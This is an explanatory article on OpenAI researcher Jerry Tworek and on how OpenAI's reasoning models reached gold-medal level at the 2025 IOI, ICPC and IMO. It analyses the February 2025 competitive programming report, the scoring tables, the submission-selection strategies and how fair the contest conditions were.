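# Jerry Tworek on OpenAI's competitive programming results at the IOI and ICPC

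## What did Jerry Tworek say about the contest results, and what was his part in them?

Jerry Tworek is a Polish researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2019 to January 2026 and led its research on reasoning models. In 2025 such models reached gold-medal level in three student contests: the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) in August and the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) in September. Tworek commented publicly on some of these results. He had also helped lead the work behind OpenAI's February 2025 report on competitive programming.

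### The contests and the models

A competitive programming problem describes a puzzle and the format of its input. The contestant writes a program that must produce the right answer within time and memory limits, and a computer marks it by running it on hidden tests. In Nile, a problem from IOI 2024, artefacts must go down the river in boats that hold one or two each. Sharing a boat is cheaper, but two artefacts can share only if their weights differ by no more than a given limit, and the program has to find the lowest total cost for each of many limits. A program that starts over for each limit gives correct answers but runs out of time on the large tests. Most of the difficulty is finding a way to reuse the work from one limit to the next.

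School pupils enter the IOI individually and have ten hours over two days to solve six problems worth 100 points each. Every problem is split into subtasks with their own points, which may be easier versions of the same question. A contestant may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and the best result on each subtask counts. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the February report, includes a program by one of the company's systems that earned 79.64 points on a problem by fully solving the first subtask and partly solving the second.

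That program would have earned nothing at the ICPC, where a problem counts only once a program passes every test. Teams rank by the number of problems solved, with time and rejected attempts deciding ties. A commenter under a post by jonathanirvings on the contest site Codeforces noted that judges return a verdict on each attempt but do not reveal which test the program failed. Each university team has three members, who share one keyboard for five hours. The winners MIT EECS interviewed in *A Satisfying Solve* took turns typing, while the other two checked each other's solutions.

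OpenAI entered reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. The intermediate text they write is called a chain of thought. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that earn a reward. Programming suits this method because passing the tests can serve as the reward, so no person has to judge the attempts. Test-time compute is the computing power the finished model uses while it answers, either on a longer chain of thought or on more attempts at the same problem. With o1, its first released reasoning model, OpenAI found that more RL and more test-time compute each improved performance.

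### Tworek's role at OpenAI

Tworek studied mathematics in Warsaw and worked as a trader before he turned to AI. He was drawn in by DQN, a DeepMind system that learned complex behaviour through RL, according to Kowalski's *GPT-5 ≈ o3.1! OpenAI Details Thinking Mechanism*, a written account of an October 2025 interview with Tworek. His first project at OpenAI was a robot hand that learned to solve a Rubik's Cube.

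Tworek worked on AI for programming well before the contests. In *Jerry Tworek's Homepage*, he lists himself as the primary contributor to Codex, a language model for writing code that OpenAI released to developers in 2021, and says that he trained the model behind the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. He also credits his team's research on code with making GPT-4 the strongest model of its time at programming challenges. According to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), he later worked on the reasoning project that OpenAI staff knew as Q*, then as Strawberry and finally as o1. His homepage describes him as the leader of the team that researched how to train language models to reason with RL. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*, he belonged to the core group behind o1 and its successor o3, and most recently ran the "Reasoning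 Models" team.

The credits of the February report sort contributors by task and list Tworek under "Leadership", with Jakub Pachocki, Lukasz Kaiser and Mark Chen. His name does not appear under model training, test-time strategy or evaluation. Ahmed El-Kishky and Mostafa Rohaninejad are credited with training the model that entered IOI 2024, and Alexander Wei, who would later lead the IMO work, is one of eight people under test-time strategy. The list names 23 people and ends with a collective entry for the contributors to o3. It does not show what leadership involved from day to day or who wrote which passage, so Tworek shares responsibility for the report's conclusions, but no sentence can be attributed to him alone.

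Tworek does not list the contests on his homepage. Its newest entries are ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, from July and August 2025, with no entry for that July's IMO result. This is consistent with his public comments, in which he credited Wei's team for the IMO. He seems to have contributed to the 2025 contest results as a research lead whose group developed the underlying methods.

### July 2025: the IMO and "very little IMO-specific work"

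On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's IMO, scoring 35 of 42 points. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without tools and within the contestants' time limits. In the same week another OpenAI model came second to a human in the heuristic contest run by AtCoder, a Japanese competition company. Heuristic contests set problems too large to solve exactly and rank programs by the quality of their answers.

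Wei and his colleague Noam Brown presented the IMO result, and Tworek added his comments on X. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), he confirmed that the model had received "very little IMO-specific work". He said that OpenAI had simply continued training its general-purpose models, and that the model produced its proofs without a special evaluation framework. He called the result a genuine research breakthrough.

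The point mattered because the mathematician Terence Tao and prediction market bettors seem to have assumed that a model of o3's type would need explicit training on IMO proofs, with expert feedback at every step, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*. Tao had doubted that anyone could hire enough people to grade long proofs for RL training. OpenAI's o3 had fallen short of a bronze medal on the same problems in an outside test a few days earlier.

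OpenAI published no description of the training, so it is unclear how little "very little" is. Google DeepMind, whose Gemini model also scored 35 points, said more about its preparation. In a statement reproduced in the round-up *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the company said it had given Gemini a curated collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints on how to approach IMO questions. Tworek's remark suggests that OpenAI did less of this, but it does not rule out that the general training included many olympiad problems.

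Jiang (2025) raised a related doubt on 20 July in a discussion forum for users of Lean, a proof-checking language. Jiang found it hard to believe, without clear evidence, that nobody had tuned the model to the IMO, and pointed out that general training techniques can produce a specialised model. For example, DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero by methods that work for many games, but the resulting model plays only Go. Jiang thought that, on a generous reading, OpenAI was describing a general-purpose model with a modest amount of help around it, which could still have been tuned to the IMO. The objection is sound within its limits. Tworek's statement covers how much work went into this one contest. Judging how general the model is requires other evidence, such as its results on tasks unlike olympiad problems.

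Tworek then wrote that all three of OpenAI's announcements that week came from the same RL system: the IMO result, second place at AtCoder, and ChatGPT agent, a product that operates a web browser and a computer on a user's behalf. ChatGPT agent ran on an earlier version, built on an older base model. On his homepage, he similarly traces the product to the technology behind o3.

Writing a proof, writing a program that finds the best approximate answer it can, and clicking through websites seem to have little in common. If one training system improved performance on all three, its methods are not specific to mathematics. But the three tasks could share a training system without sharing a model. Tworek did not claim that the model that solved the IMO problems could also have placed second at AtCoder, and his comment about the older base model shows that at least one of the three results came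 from a different model. He also did not say what the shared system consisted of. It could have been only the learning algorithm and the software that runs it, with separate problems and rewards for each task, or it could have included the training problems as well. In the first case, his remark is mainly a report about engineering.

Wei had said that OpenAI did not plan to release the IMO model or a similar one for several months. Tworek was somewhat more optimistic and thought a release was possible by the end of the year.

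### August and September 2025: the programming contests

Tworek is not known to have commented on OpenAI's August 2025 IOI result. The newsletter Smol AI tags him in its issue on the result, along with Wei, Brown, El-Kishky and Sheryl Hsu, but its summary includes no statement from him. His colleagues made OpenAI's statements about its IOI performance.

After OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems at the ICPC World Finals in September, Tworek said that OpenAI would probably not enter further contests because the next frontier was more exciting. The remark is available only in an English version of a Chinese article, so it has probably been translated twice, and its gist is more reliable than its wording. It is also easy to confuse with a statement by Rohaninejad, who worked on the ICPC entry. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming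 contest* reports that Rohaninejad called the result a fitting end to the year's run of contests and said that the next frontier was systems that discover new knowledge. Tworek may well have meant the same thing, but only Rohaninejad is on record as saying what that frontier was.

Technical questions about the ICPC entry also went to others. El-Kishky confirmed to Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, that the models could run code during the contest but had no access to the internet.

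Tworek's remark proved wrong as a forecast about OpenAI. In 2026, after he had left, the company entered AtCoder's finals again and beat every human in both the heuristic and the algorithmic contest. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* reports that OpenAI's system solved all five algorithmic problems, including two that none of the twelve human finalists solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* named the IOI of August 2026 as the company's likely next target. The remark is better evidence of his own priorities in September 2025, when he seems to have thought that OpenAI's researchers had little left to learn from contests.

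### October 2025: the MAD Podcast

Tworek gave a longer explanation in October, in an hour-long interview with Matt Turck, host of the MAD Podcast. Kowalski's article summarizes the interview and adds commentary, so it can be cited for the substance of what Tworek said but not for his exact words.

Tworek's explanation of the contest results was modest. He said OpenAI's researchers had long used programming puzzles to test their ideas about RL, and strong competition results were a by-product of that research. The February report says such puzzles are useful because a computer can grade the solutions objectively. A researcher who changes the training method can try it on a large set of problems, have the attempts graded automatically, and compare the success rate with that of the old method. On this account, the ICPC result is primarily a sign that the RL research was working.

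The same history makes the claim of generality harder to assess. Researchers who judge their methods by results on programming puzzles will tend to keep the ones that suit such puzzles. This can happen even if no one prepares a model for the ICPC, and it is consistent with what Tworek said in July about the lack of IMO-specific work. A programming contest is then a fair test on new problems, but in the field where OpenAI had tested its methods most.

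Tworek thought the methods would carry over to other fields. He argued that RL can work wherever someone can evaluate the results and calculate a feedback signal from them, even if the answers are not simply right or wrong. The IMO result gives this some support, since a proof in ordinary language cannot be checked by running tests and somebody or something has to read it. OpenAI did not disclose how it rewarded such proofs in training. The condition can also be hard to meet. A program for an IOI problem is graded within seconds, but the quality of a research plan or a large software design may take months to show, and experts may still disagree about it.

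Tworek acknowledged that a model could be good at puzzles without being very useful. He described o1 as mainly good at solving puzzles, and more a technical demonstration than a product. This is a significant admission because he led the work on o1, and the system OpenAI entered at IOI 2024 was a version of it with further training on code. He came to trust reasoning models fully only with o3, which could use tools, draw on information from several sources and persist in looking for an answer. He regarded GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August, as a further step along the same line, in effect an "o3.1".

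Contests also differ from ordinary use in how long a model can take. Tworek said longer reasoning tends to give better results, and in OpenAI's internal tests models could work on their own for half an hour, an hour or longer. Teams at the ICPC have five hours, but most users dislike waiting, so OpenAI offers settings with more and with less reasoning. Tworek saw the remaining difficulty as one of product design, because people need a practical way to use a model that takes an hour.

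Tworek also did not think that RL was enough by itself, and he rejected the view that pure RL is the only path to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. In his view, RL and pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, need each other. This is consistent with the February report, which attributes o3's performance to "large-scale RL training alone", because "alone" there means without human-designed procedures for choosing among the model's attempts. o3 was a pretrained language model like the others. Tworek also warned that RL is delicate and can go wrong in more ways than pretraining, comparing RL to making semiconductors and pretraining to making steel.

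Apparently late in 2025, Tworek answered a question from Gary Marcus, a critic of OpenAI, who had asked whether the IMO model would replace the GPT-5 series or serve as a specialist for certain tasks. Tworek replied that OpenAI had never released a narrowly focused model, and that a much better version of this one would come out in the following months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher reveals details of new AI model with potential performance leap*. His first claim is hard to reconcile with Codex, a model for code that OpenAI released in 2021 and that Tworek himself had trained, unless programming as a whole counts as a broad field. He was more careful about what the new model would achieve, writing that it would "obviously not fix all the limitations" of current language models, only some of them.

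## What did the February 2025 report find?

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, the OpenAI report Tworek helped lead, compares two ways of getting good contest results from a reasoning model. People can design the model's test-time strategy, which is its procedure for generating, checking and choosing among attempts, or the model can learn one through RL. The report covers o1, a general-purpose model; o1-ioi, the version of o1 that entered IOI 2024 with a hand-designed strategy; and early checkpoints of o3, which are versions saved during development.

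o3 did far better than o1-ioi without the elaborate strategy, and the researchers concluded that the learned approach had won. The scores, which are those of early 2025, leave little doubt that o3 was the stronger system. They are less informative about why.

### How o1-ioi chose its submissions

OpenAI continued o1's RL training, emphasizing difficult programming problems, and taught the model to answer in the IOI's submission format. The resulting model could write a C++ program, run it and revise it within a single attempt, and people designed all the steps that followed.

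Their strategy took advantage of the IOI's scoring by subtask. The researchers made one copy of the problem statement for each subtask, removed the information about the other subtasks, and had o1-ioi generate 10,000 programs per copy. (Elsewhere the report gives the figure as 10,000 per problem.) The system could submit only 50 programs per problem, so it had to find the few good ones without access to the official tests.

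The system first made its own tests. The model wrote programs that generate random inputs for the subtask, and others, called validators, that check whether an input obeys the subtask's limits. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it. After collecting 256 inputs, it ran the candidate programs on all of them and grouped programs with identical outputs into clusters. Clustering keeps the system from using all its submissions on programs that make the same mistake, though it does not show which outputs are right.

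The system then ranked the clusters by the average score of their programs, minus a penalty for each submission already made from the cluster. A learned scoring function rated each program, with deductions for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the sample tests in the problem statement. To set the size of the penalties, the researchers tried random values on problems from earlier IOIs and simulated the results.

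Finally, the system submitted programs for each subtask in turn, starting with the hardest and taking the best program from the top cluster each time. It stopped submitting for a subtask once it had full marks there. When a harder subtask included all the cases of a solved one, the system could discard any program that gave different answers on those cases from the solved subtask's program.

### How o3 checked its own programs

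For o3, the researchers dropped nearly all of this. They gave the model the whole problem in one prompt, generated 1,024 attempts, and submitted the 50 that had used the most test-time compute. The model now did much of the checking within each attempt.

According to the report, when a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second, brute-force program, which tries every possibility. Such a program is far too slow for a contest's large tests, but it is simple enough that it is probably correct. o3 ran both programs on small inputs and compared the answers. In the printed example, it generated random strings of one to four letters, using only "a" and "b". The slow program listed all the answers in order, and o3 compared the first, middle and last with the fast program's output and found no mismatch.

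Human contestants do the same and call it stress testing. It catches many errors because two programs that work in different ways rarely fail on the same input. But testing on four-letter strings doesn't show whether a program is fast enough on long ones, and if o3 has misread the problem, both programs will probably contain the same mistake.

The researchers presented the habit as a strategy that o3 discovered through RL. They noted that it partly reproduces o1-ioi's hand-designed strategy, which also compared programs on inputs the model had written. "Discovered" may be too strong, because programmers have discussed stress testing online for years. The technique was probably in o3's pretraining data, and RL may mainly have taught the model when to use it. It is also unclear how much the habit contributed to the scores, because OpenAI published only one example, without a count of how often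 o3 did this or a score for o3 without it.

### The scores at IOI 2024

| System | Submissions per problem | How they were chosen | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random (average) | 156 |
| o1-ioi, live | 50 | Hand-designed strategy | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 |
| o3, tested afterwards | 50 | Most test-time compute | 395.64 |

The threshold for a gold medal was about 360 points. o1-ioi's score of 213 is the only real contest result. The model earned it under the contestants' time and submission limits, and the score placed it in the 49th percentile. The Decoder described it as narrowly missing bronze.

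The hand-designed strategy scored 57 points more than random selection. But at this stage, recognising good programs was still a bigger problem for the system than writing them. o1-ioi had written much better programs than the ones it submitted, including a complete solution to Nile, the problem about artefacts and boats. Raising the limit to 10,000 submissions added 206 points to the random score, and the strategy achieved little more than a quarter of that gain.

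Saengja, a former IOI bronze medallist, argues in *o1-ioi and o3 in competitive programming* that o1-ioi already had the solutions in its weights but needed thousands of attempts to find them, and that RL made them easier to find in o3. This explains only part of the improvement, because o3 scored 33 points more with 50 submissions than o1-ioi did with 10,000. If o1-ioi generated only 10,000 programs per problem, even perfect selection among them would have left it behind o3. So o3 was also better at solving the problems.

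The report gives no IOI score for plain o1, so it doesn't show how much the specialised system added. *Open R1* (2025), from the AI company Hugging Face, partly fills this gap. It tested more than 40 models on the IOI 2024 problems, with 50 programs per subtask and a rotation similar to o1-ioi's. None reached a medal, but plain o1 came very close to bronze. o1-ioi finished at about the same level with extra training and 200 times as many programs per subtask. The comparison is loose, since Hugging Face may have tested a later version of o1 than the one OpenAI built on. Still, the specialised system may have gained less at the IOI than its complexity suggests.

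### The Codeforces ratings

OpenAI also estimated how its models would rank on Codeforces, which gives its contestants a rating similar to the Elo rating in chess. The founder of the site, MikeMirzayanov, explained that the formula gives the probability that one contestant will finish above another. For contestants A and B with ratings R_A and R_B, the standard Elo version is:

P(A finishes above B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

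Two contestants with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of beating the other, and a contestant rated 400 points higher has about a 91% chance. The report omits the "1 +" from the formula, evidently by mistake, since without it two equally rated contestants would each be certain to beat the other.

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a model without reasoning training | 808 | 11th |
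| o1-preview, an earlier version of o1 | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, no test-time strategy | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the sample tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

o3's lead over the full o1-ioi system is 510 points. Ten to the power of −510/400 is about 0.053, and 1/1.053 is about 0.95, so o3 would be expected to finish higher in about 95% of contests.

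The three o1-ioi rows show the value of the hand-designed strategy most clearly, because they all use the same model. The full strategy added 407 points to the model's rating, 285 of them from rejecting programs that failed the sample tests. The extra training on code had added only 134 points to o1's rating.

The researchers simulated 12 Codeforces contests from December 2023 to August 2024 rather than entering the models in them. They worked out where each model would have placed, then looked for the rating that made those places most likely. A model could submit ten programs per problem and got credit if any of them passed the full tests. This gave the models an advantage over people, who see only the results of preliminary tests during a contest. The researchers argued that the preliminary tests in Division 1, the harder tier of contests, are usually strict, and that o3 seldom failed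 many times before it succeeded. Codeforces also rewards speed, but they gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts. Its actual speed would have earned it a higher rating.

Even so, a model's rating depends heavily on the number of attempts. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model that OpenAI released after the report. At medium effort, its rating was 1793 with one attempt per problem and 2334 with ten. OpenAI had reported 2719 for o4-mini with several attempts and a terminal for running code, and Zheng and colleagues suspected that the terminal accounted for most of the gap between 2334 and 2719. o3's 2724 is therefore best read as a rating for o3 with its tools and ten submissions. It is useful for comparing o3 with OpenAI's other systems, but only roughly comparable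 with a person's rating.

### The software engineering tests

The researchers also wanted to know whether reasoning helps with ordinary programming work, and used two sets of tasks to find out.

HackerRank Astra has 65 multi-file projects, mostly in front-end web development, in which the model has to add a feature. GPT-4o solved 50.91% on the first attempt, o1-preview 60.89% and o1 63.92%. OpenAI did not report a result for o3. OpenAI's researchers took these scores as evidence that reasoning helps with practical work, but HackerRank's own paper makes the case look weaker. *HackerRank-ASTRA* (Xing, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) reports 62.74% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model without o1's kind of reasoning training. Only GPT-4o differed significantly from the others, so o1's lead over Claude and o1-preview may be chance.

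The evidence from SWE-bench Verified is stronger. This benchmark has 500 real problems from public software projects, and a model succeeds if its change to the code passes the project's tests. o1-preview scored 8.1 percentage points higher than GPT-4o, o1 gained another 8.6, and o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1. Every model had five tries per problem. The researchers used no specialised test-time strategy here, so the gain did not depend on methods built for contests. Part of the gain may reflect training in tool use, since o1-preview was not trained to run code or edit files and worked through an outside framework.

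OpenAI has since stopped using this benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, most often tests that reject correct solutions. Such faults lower every model's score, so they are unlikely to have produced o3's lead. Memorisation is a bigger concern, because OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 and recent models from Anthropic and Google could recall details of some problems or their fixes, which suggests that they had seen them in training. OpenAI did not report the same check on o3, so it is unclear whether memorisation contributed to its 22.8-point lead.

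The SWE-bench result is the best evidence in the report that o3's improvement extended beyond contests. But both contests and SWE-bench use programming tasks graded by automatic tests, so the results provide little evidence about reasoning in other fields.

### Was RL alone enough?

The researchers concluded from the IOI results that large-scale RL alone can produce state-of-the-art performance in coding and reasoning, and that the techniques o3 learned had made o1-ioi's clustering and selection unnecessary.

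Memorisation is unlikely to explain the contest scores. All the test contests took place after the training data's cut-off, and the researchers searched that data for the problems without finding them. Outsiders cannot repeat the search, but the contest dates are public. During training, the researchers tracked progress on other Codeforces problems, mainly from the easier Division 2, and built the Division 1 test set only after the model was doing very well on those. Tracking progress this way does not leak any answers, but it fits Tworek's account of OpenAI using contest puzzles to test its models.

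The main weakness is that o3 and o1-ioi differed in much more than their test-time strategy. o3 had far more training compute than o1, the model behind o1-ioi. The o3 checkpoint tested on the IOI problems was also later than the one with the Codeforces rating and had more recent training data, so the two headline results come from different versions of o3. OpenAI did not report results for o3 with o1-ioi's strategy or for o1-ioi with o3's simple rule, so the effect of the strategy can't be separated from the other differences. o3 reached a gold-medal score without the hand-designed strategy, but the strategy might have raised that score.

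People also decided to have o3 generate 1,024 attempts at each IOI problem and to submit the 50 that used the most test-time compute. This selection rule requires no knowledge of programming, but OpenAI didn't report a score for 50 random attempts, so how much the rule affected the score is unknown.

Selecting among attempts clearly mattered on Codeforces. The system generated 1,162 attempts per problem and used a learned scoring function to pick the ten it submitted. According to the report's per-problem results, o3 solved seven problems for which ten randomly chosen attempts would have included a correct one at most 11% of the time. On two of these, only 6 of the 1,162 attempts were correct. Because the scoring function was learned, these results are compatible with the researchers' claim about hand-designed strategies. But a user who asked o3 to solve one of these problems once would almost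 certainly have received a wrong program.

o3's IOI rule does not work for every model either. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) tried a similar rule on the IOI 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Submitting the programs with the longest reasoning earned 277.36 points, fewer than random selection (300.10), while a clustering strategy inspired by o1-ioi's earned 446.75. Among reports from other developers, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a rule like o3's, applied after some filtering, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a hand-designed procedure with many rounds of submissions.

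The strongest models no longer need either. On 29 October 2026, Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) leaderboard listed Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra with full marks on three years of IOI problems. Each model worked in a general-purpose coding tool, could test its program freely, and submitted one solution per problem without seeing an official score.

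## How did OpenAI's systems perform at the IOI and ICPC in 2025?

OpenAI's entry at IOI 2025 scored 533.29 points out of 600, well above the gold-medal threshold and behind only five human contestants. At the ICPC World Finals a month later, its entry solved all twelve problems, one more than the winning team. OpenAI used general-purpose models both times and said it had trained none of them for the contest. It disclosed little about how much computing power it used or how many programs its models wrote.

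### IOI 2025

The olympiad took place in Sucre, Bolivia, from 27 July to 3 August. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025), OpenAI entered an online track for AI systems, under the same limits as the human contestants of five hours a day and 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI said the system had no internet access. Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI reported that it came first among the AI entrants and would have ranked sixth among the 330 human contestants.

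OpenAI's system scored 95 points above the gold threshold of 438.3. It earned full marks on three problems and 93, 75.29 and 65 on the others, according to a table by Samadi and colleagues. Hengxi Liu, the human champion, scored 591.23 and lost points on only one problem, the one on which OpenAI's system got 65.

The test-time strategy was much simpler than the one OpenAI had designed for o1-ioi a year earlier. Several general-purpose reasoning models wrote programs, and another model and a basic heuristic chose which to submit. Noam Brown said that the best model in this ensemble was the one that had produced the IMO result. His team had found that it was also strong at programming, and entered it unmodified. He suggested that by the following year the model itself might do better than any strategy his team could build around it.

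According to Brown, one model wrote both olympiad proofs and olympiad programs. Tworek's July remark about a shared RL system did not specify whether one model could do several kinds of task. OpenAI published only the ensemble's score, so it is unclear how the model Brown described would have done alone.

In the IOI's *General Assembly Minutes of the Meetings* (2025), the olympiad's president, Sun Teck Tan, tells the national delegations that one company was competing on site under supervision and four others were taking part off site, where "the extent of human intervention could not be guaranteed". The minutes do not name the companies, but OpenAI was presumably one of the four, since it competed online. This is not evidence that anyone helped its system, but we have only OpenAI's word that no one did. The minutes also indicate that OpenAI's first place among AI systems was out of about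 five.

Many delegates were unhappy with the arrangement and complained repeatedly about a lack of transparency. A member of the technical committee could not tell them what the companies were paying to take part, and OpenAI was also one of the olympiad's new sponsors. In a straw poll, a solid majority said they were "mostly okay" with that year's AI contest, on the understanding that this did not imply support for future ones. Companies had to wait a week before announcing results, and Australia's delegation asked for strict enforcement of the publicity rules because of some companies' social media claims about other competitions.

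### The 2025 ICPC World Finals

The ICPC finals took place in Baku on 4 September, with 139 university teams. St. Petersburg State University placed first on the final scoreboard (ICPC, 2025). Google DeepMind entered Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its Gemini model that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel.

| Entrant | Problems solved | Submissions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | 20 |
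| St. Petersburg State University | 11 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 | 17 |

OpenAI's system solved eleven problems on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth. In a statement quoted by Willison, Mostafa Rohaninejad said that GPT-5 and an unreleased experimental reasoning model both wrote candidate programs, and that the experimental model chose which to submit. He said GPT-5 wrote correct programs for eleven problems and the experimental model solved the last one.

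The experimental model picked out GPT-5's correct programs, so the score of eleven was not GPT-5's alone. OpenAI did not say how many wrong programs GPT-5 had written for the same problems. Someone using only GPT-5 would have had to find the right ones some other way. Rohaninejad said the entry had "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever", which seems fair if it means that people designed no selection procedure for the contest, though a model still did the selecting.

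Gemini solved eight problems in 45 minutes and two more within three hours. It solved Problem C, which no university team solved, within the first half hour. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, put its total time at 677 minutes, which would have placed it second among the university teams. The ICPC adds up the times at which a team solves each problem, so totals can exceed the contest's five hours.

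Problem C involves a network of ducts that carries liquid to a set of reservoirs. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, and the program must find the combination of settings that fills all the reservoirs as quickly as possible. There are infinitely many combinations, so the program can't try them all. The slowest reservoir determines the total time, so the aim is to make the lowest fill rate as high as possible, where a reservoir's fill rate is the fraction of it that fills per minute.

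Gemini gave each reservoir a priority w_i, where the priorities are not negative and add up to 1. For fixed priorities, the best setting is the one with the largest weighted total flow, and a standard technique called dynamic programming can find it. The minimax theorem connects this easier problem to the original one:

max_x min_i f_i(x) = min_w max_x Σ_i w_i f_i(x)

The program therefore has to find the priorities for which the best weighted flow is smallest. Plotted against the priorities, that flow forms a bowl-shaped surface with a single lowest level, which makes the search fast. A ternary search compares two points inside a range and discards the part that cannot contain the minimum. Gemini nested such searches to handle several priorities at once.

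OpenAI's system also solved Problem C, but it is uncertain which of its models did. The Decoder later wrote that no human team had solved the problem that took OpenAI nine submissions. St. Petersburg solved every problem except C, so that problem would be C, and the experimental model would have solved it. However, a Codeforces commenter under jonathanirvings's post understood OpenAI to be claiming that GPT-5 had solved Problem C.

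### How equal were the conditions?

There is little reason to doubt that OpenAI's programs were correct. The Decoder reported that an official ICPC judge evaluated them in parallel with the teams' submissions. The ICPC also confirmed Gemini's solutions, but Lin and Cheng note that the ICPC's review did not cover DeepMind's system, its processes or the underlying model.

The AI systems did not work in the same environment as the human teams. Gemini competed remotely and started ten minutes late. OpenAI submitted its programs through a special AI test environment attached to the local judge. Commenters on Codeforces objected to the entry announcement's description of OpenAI's team as "not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment", and one suspected that OpenAI had secured better starting conditions than DeepMind. Some exemption was unavoidable because models of this size cannot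 run on a contest computer, but it is unclear from that description which restrictions did not apply to OpenAI.

Another commenter found the order of OpenAI's solutions suspicious, because the system finished Problem C before some easier problems. A reply suggested that OpenAI ran a copy of the system on each problem at the same time, which would also explain why many of the submissions came close together. OpenAI does not seem to have confirmed this, but it is plausible. Working on every problem at once would be an advantage over three students who share a keyboard and have to decide which problem to try first.

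Penalties for rejected attempts could not have changed OpenAI's ranking, because the ICPC uses penalty time only to break ties and no other entrant solved twelve problems. The ICPC adds 20 minutes for each rejected attempt at a problem the team eventually solves, so OpenAI's eight failed attempts at the hardest problem would have added 160 minutes.

One commenter worried that, without a limit on submissions, an AI system could submit thousands of programs and work out the hidden tests from the verdicts. A convincing reply was that OpenAI and Gemini had made far too few submissions for that.

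However, the low counts don't show how efficiently OpenAI's systems solved the problems in five hours, because a system can write thousands of programs, test them in private and submit only one. The commenter who answered the worry about hidden tests also asked how many solutions the systems had generated and whether they had tested them locally. El-Kishky confirmed that OpenAI's models could run code, which answers only the second question. OpenAI did not publish the number of attempts or the cost. Samadi and colleagues similarly complain that OpenAI disclosed neither the compute budget nor the method for its IOI entry.

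Outsiders also couldn't rerun the experiment because one of the models was unreleased, and some commenters doubted that this model existed. Another commenter pointed to a public collection of the solutions, which lets anyone check the programs but not how the models arrived at them.

### Gold with an open model

Samadi and colleagues at NVIDIA tried to reach gold on the IOI 2025 problems with a method others could repeat. They combined OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b with GenCluster, a hand-designed test-time strategy.

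GenCluster has the model write 5,000 programs for each of the 39 subtasks. It then groups the candidates by their outputs, as o1-ioi's strategy did. The new step is a tournament in which each group enters its program with the longest reasoning and plays ten matches against randomly chosen groups. In each match, the model reads both programs and picks the better one. GenCluster then submits programs from the groups with the most wins.

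The resulting score of 446.75 was eight points above the gold threshold. Simpler ways of ranking the groups scored close to the 300.10 points of random selection. Ranking by size scored 299.87, and ranking by agreement with the most common outputs scored 314.22, probably because correct programs for the hardest subtasks are too rare to win a vote. Long reasoning was a useful sign among programs that behave alike, as the score fell to 406.49 when each group's representative was chosen at random.

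The result has limits. Samadi and colleagues ran the test after the contest, and the gold score comes from a single run, so another run might fall below the threshold. The test also took a lot of computation. The model generated about 7.3 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) to produce the programs, and the tournament used about the same number.

GenCluster's results complicate the February report's conclusion that RL had made hand-designed strategies unnecessary. A hand-designed strategy added 147 points over random selection for gpt-oss-120b, compared with 57 for o1-ioi at IOI 2024. OpenAI's entry scored 87 points more than GenCluster with much simpler selection, which suggests that a stronger model needs less help from a designed strategy. But without knowing how many attempts OpenAI's entry made, we can't tell how much of its lead came from better reasoning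 and how much from more sampling. Both systems also used a model to choose among programs, although in GenCluster the model judged matches in a tournament that people had designed.

### Contest results in 2026

The 2025 scores are no longer the best. By March 2026, *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, an open model with 30 billion parameters, had reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems of the IMO, the IOI and the ICPC.

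In August, NVIDIA ran a system on the IOI 2026 problems during the contest in Tashkent, before the problems were public. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 535.4. The gold threshold was 361.12, and the best human contestant, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27, which People's Daily Online confirms in *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). The system followed the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access, but the run was unofficial and the organisers did not supervise it.

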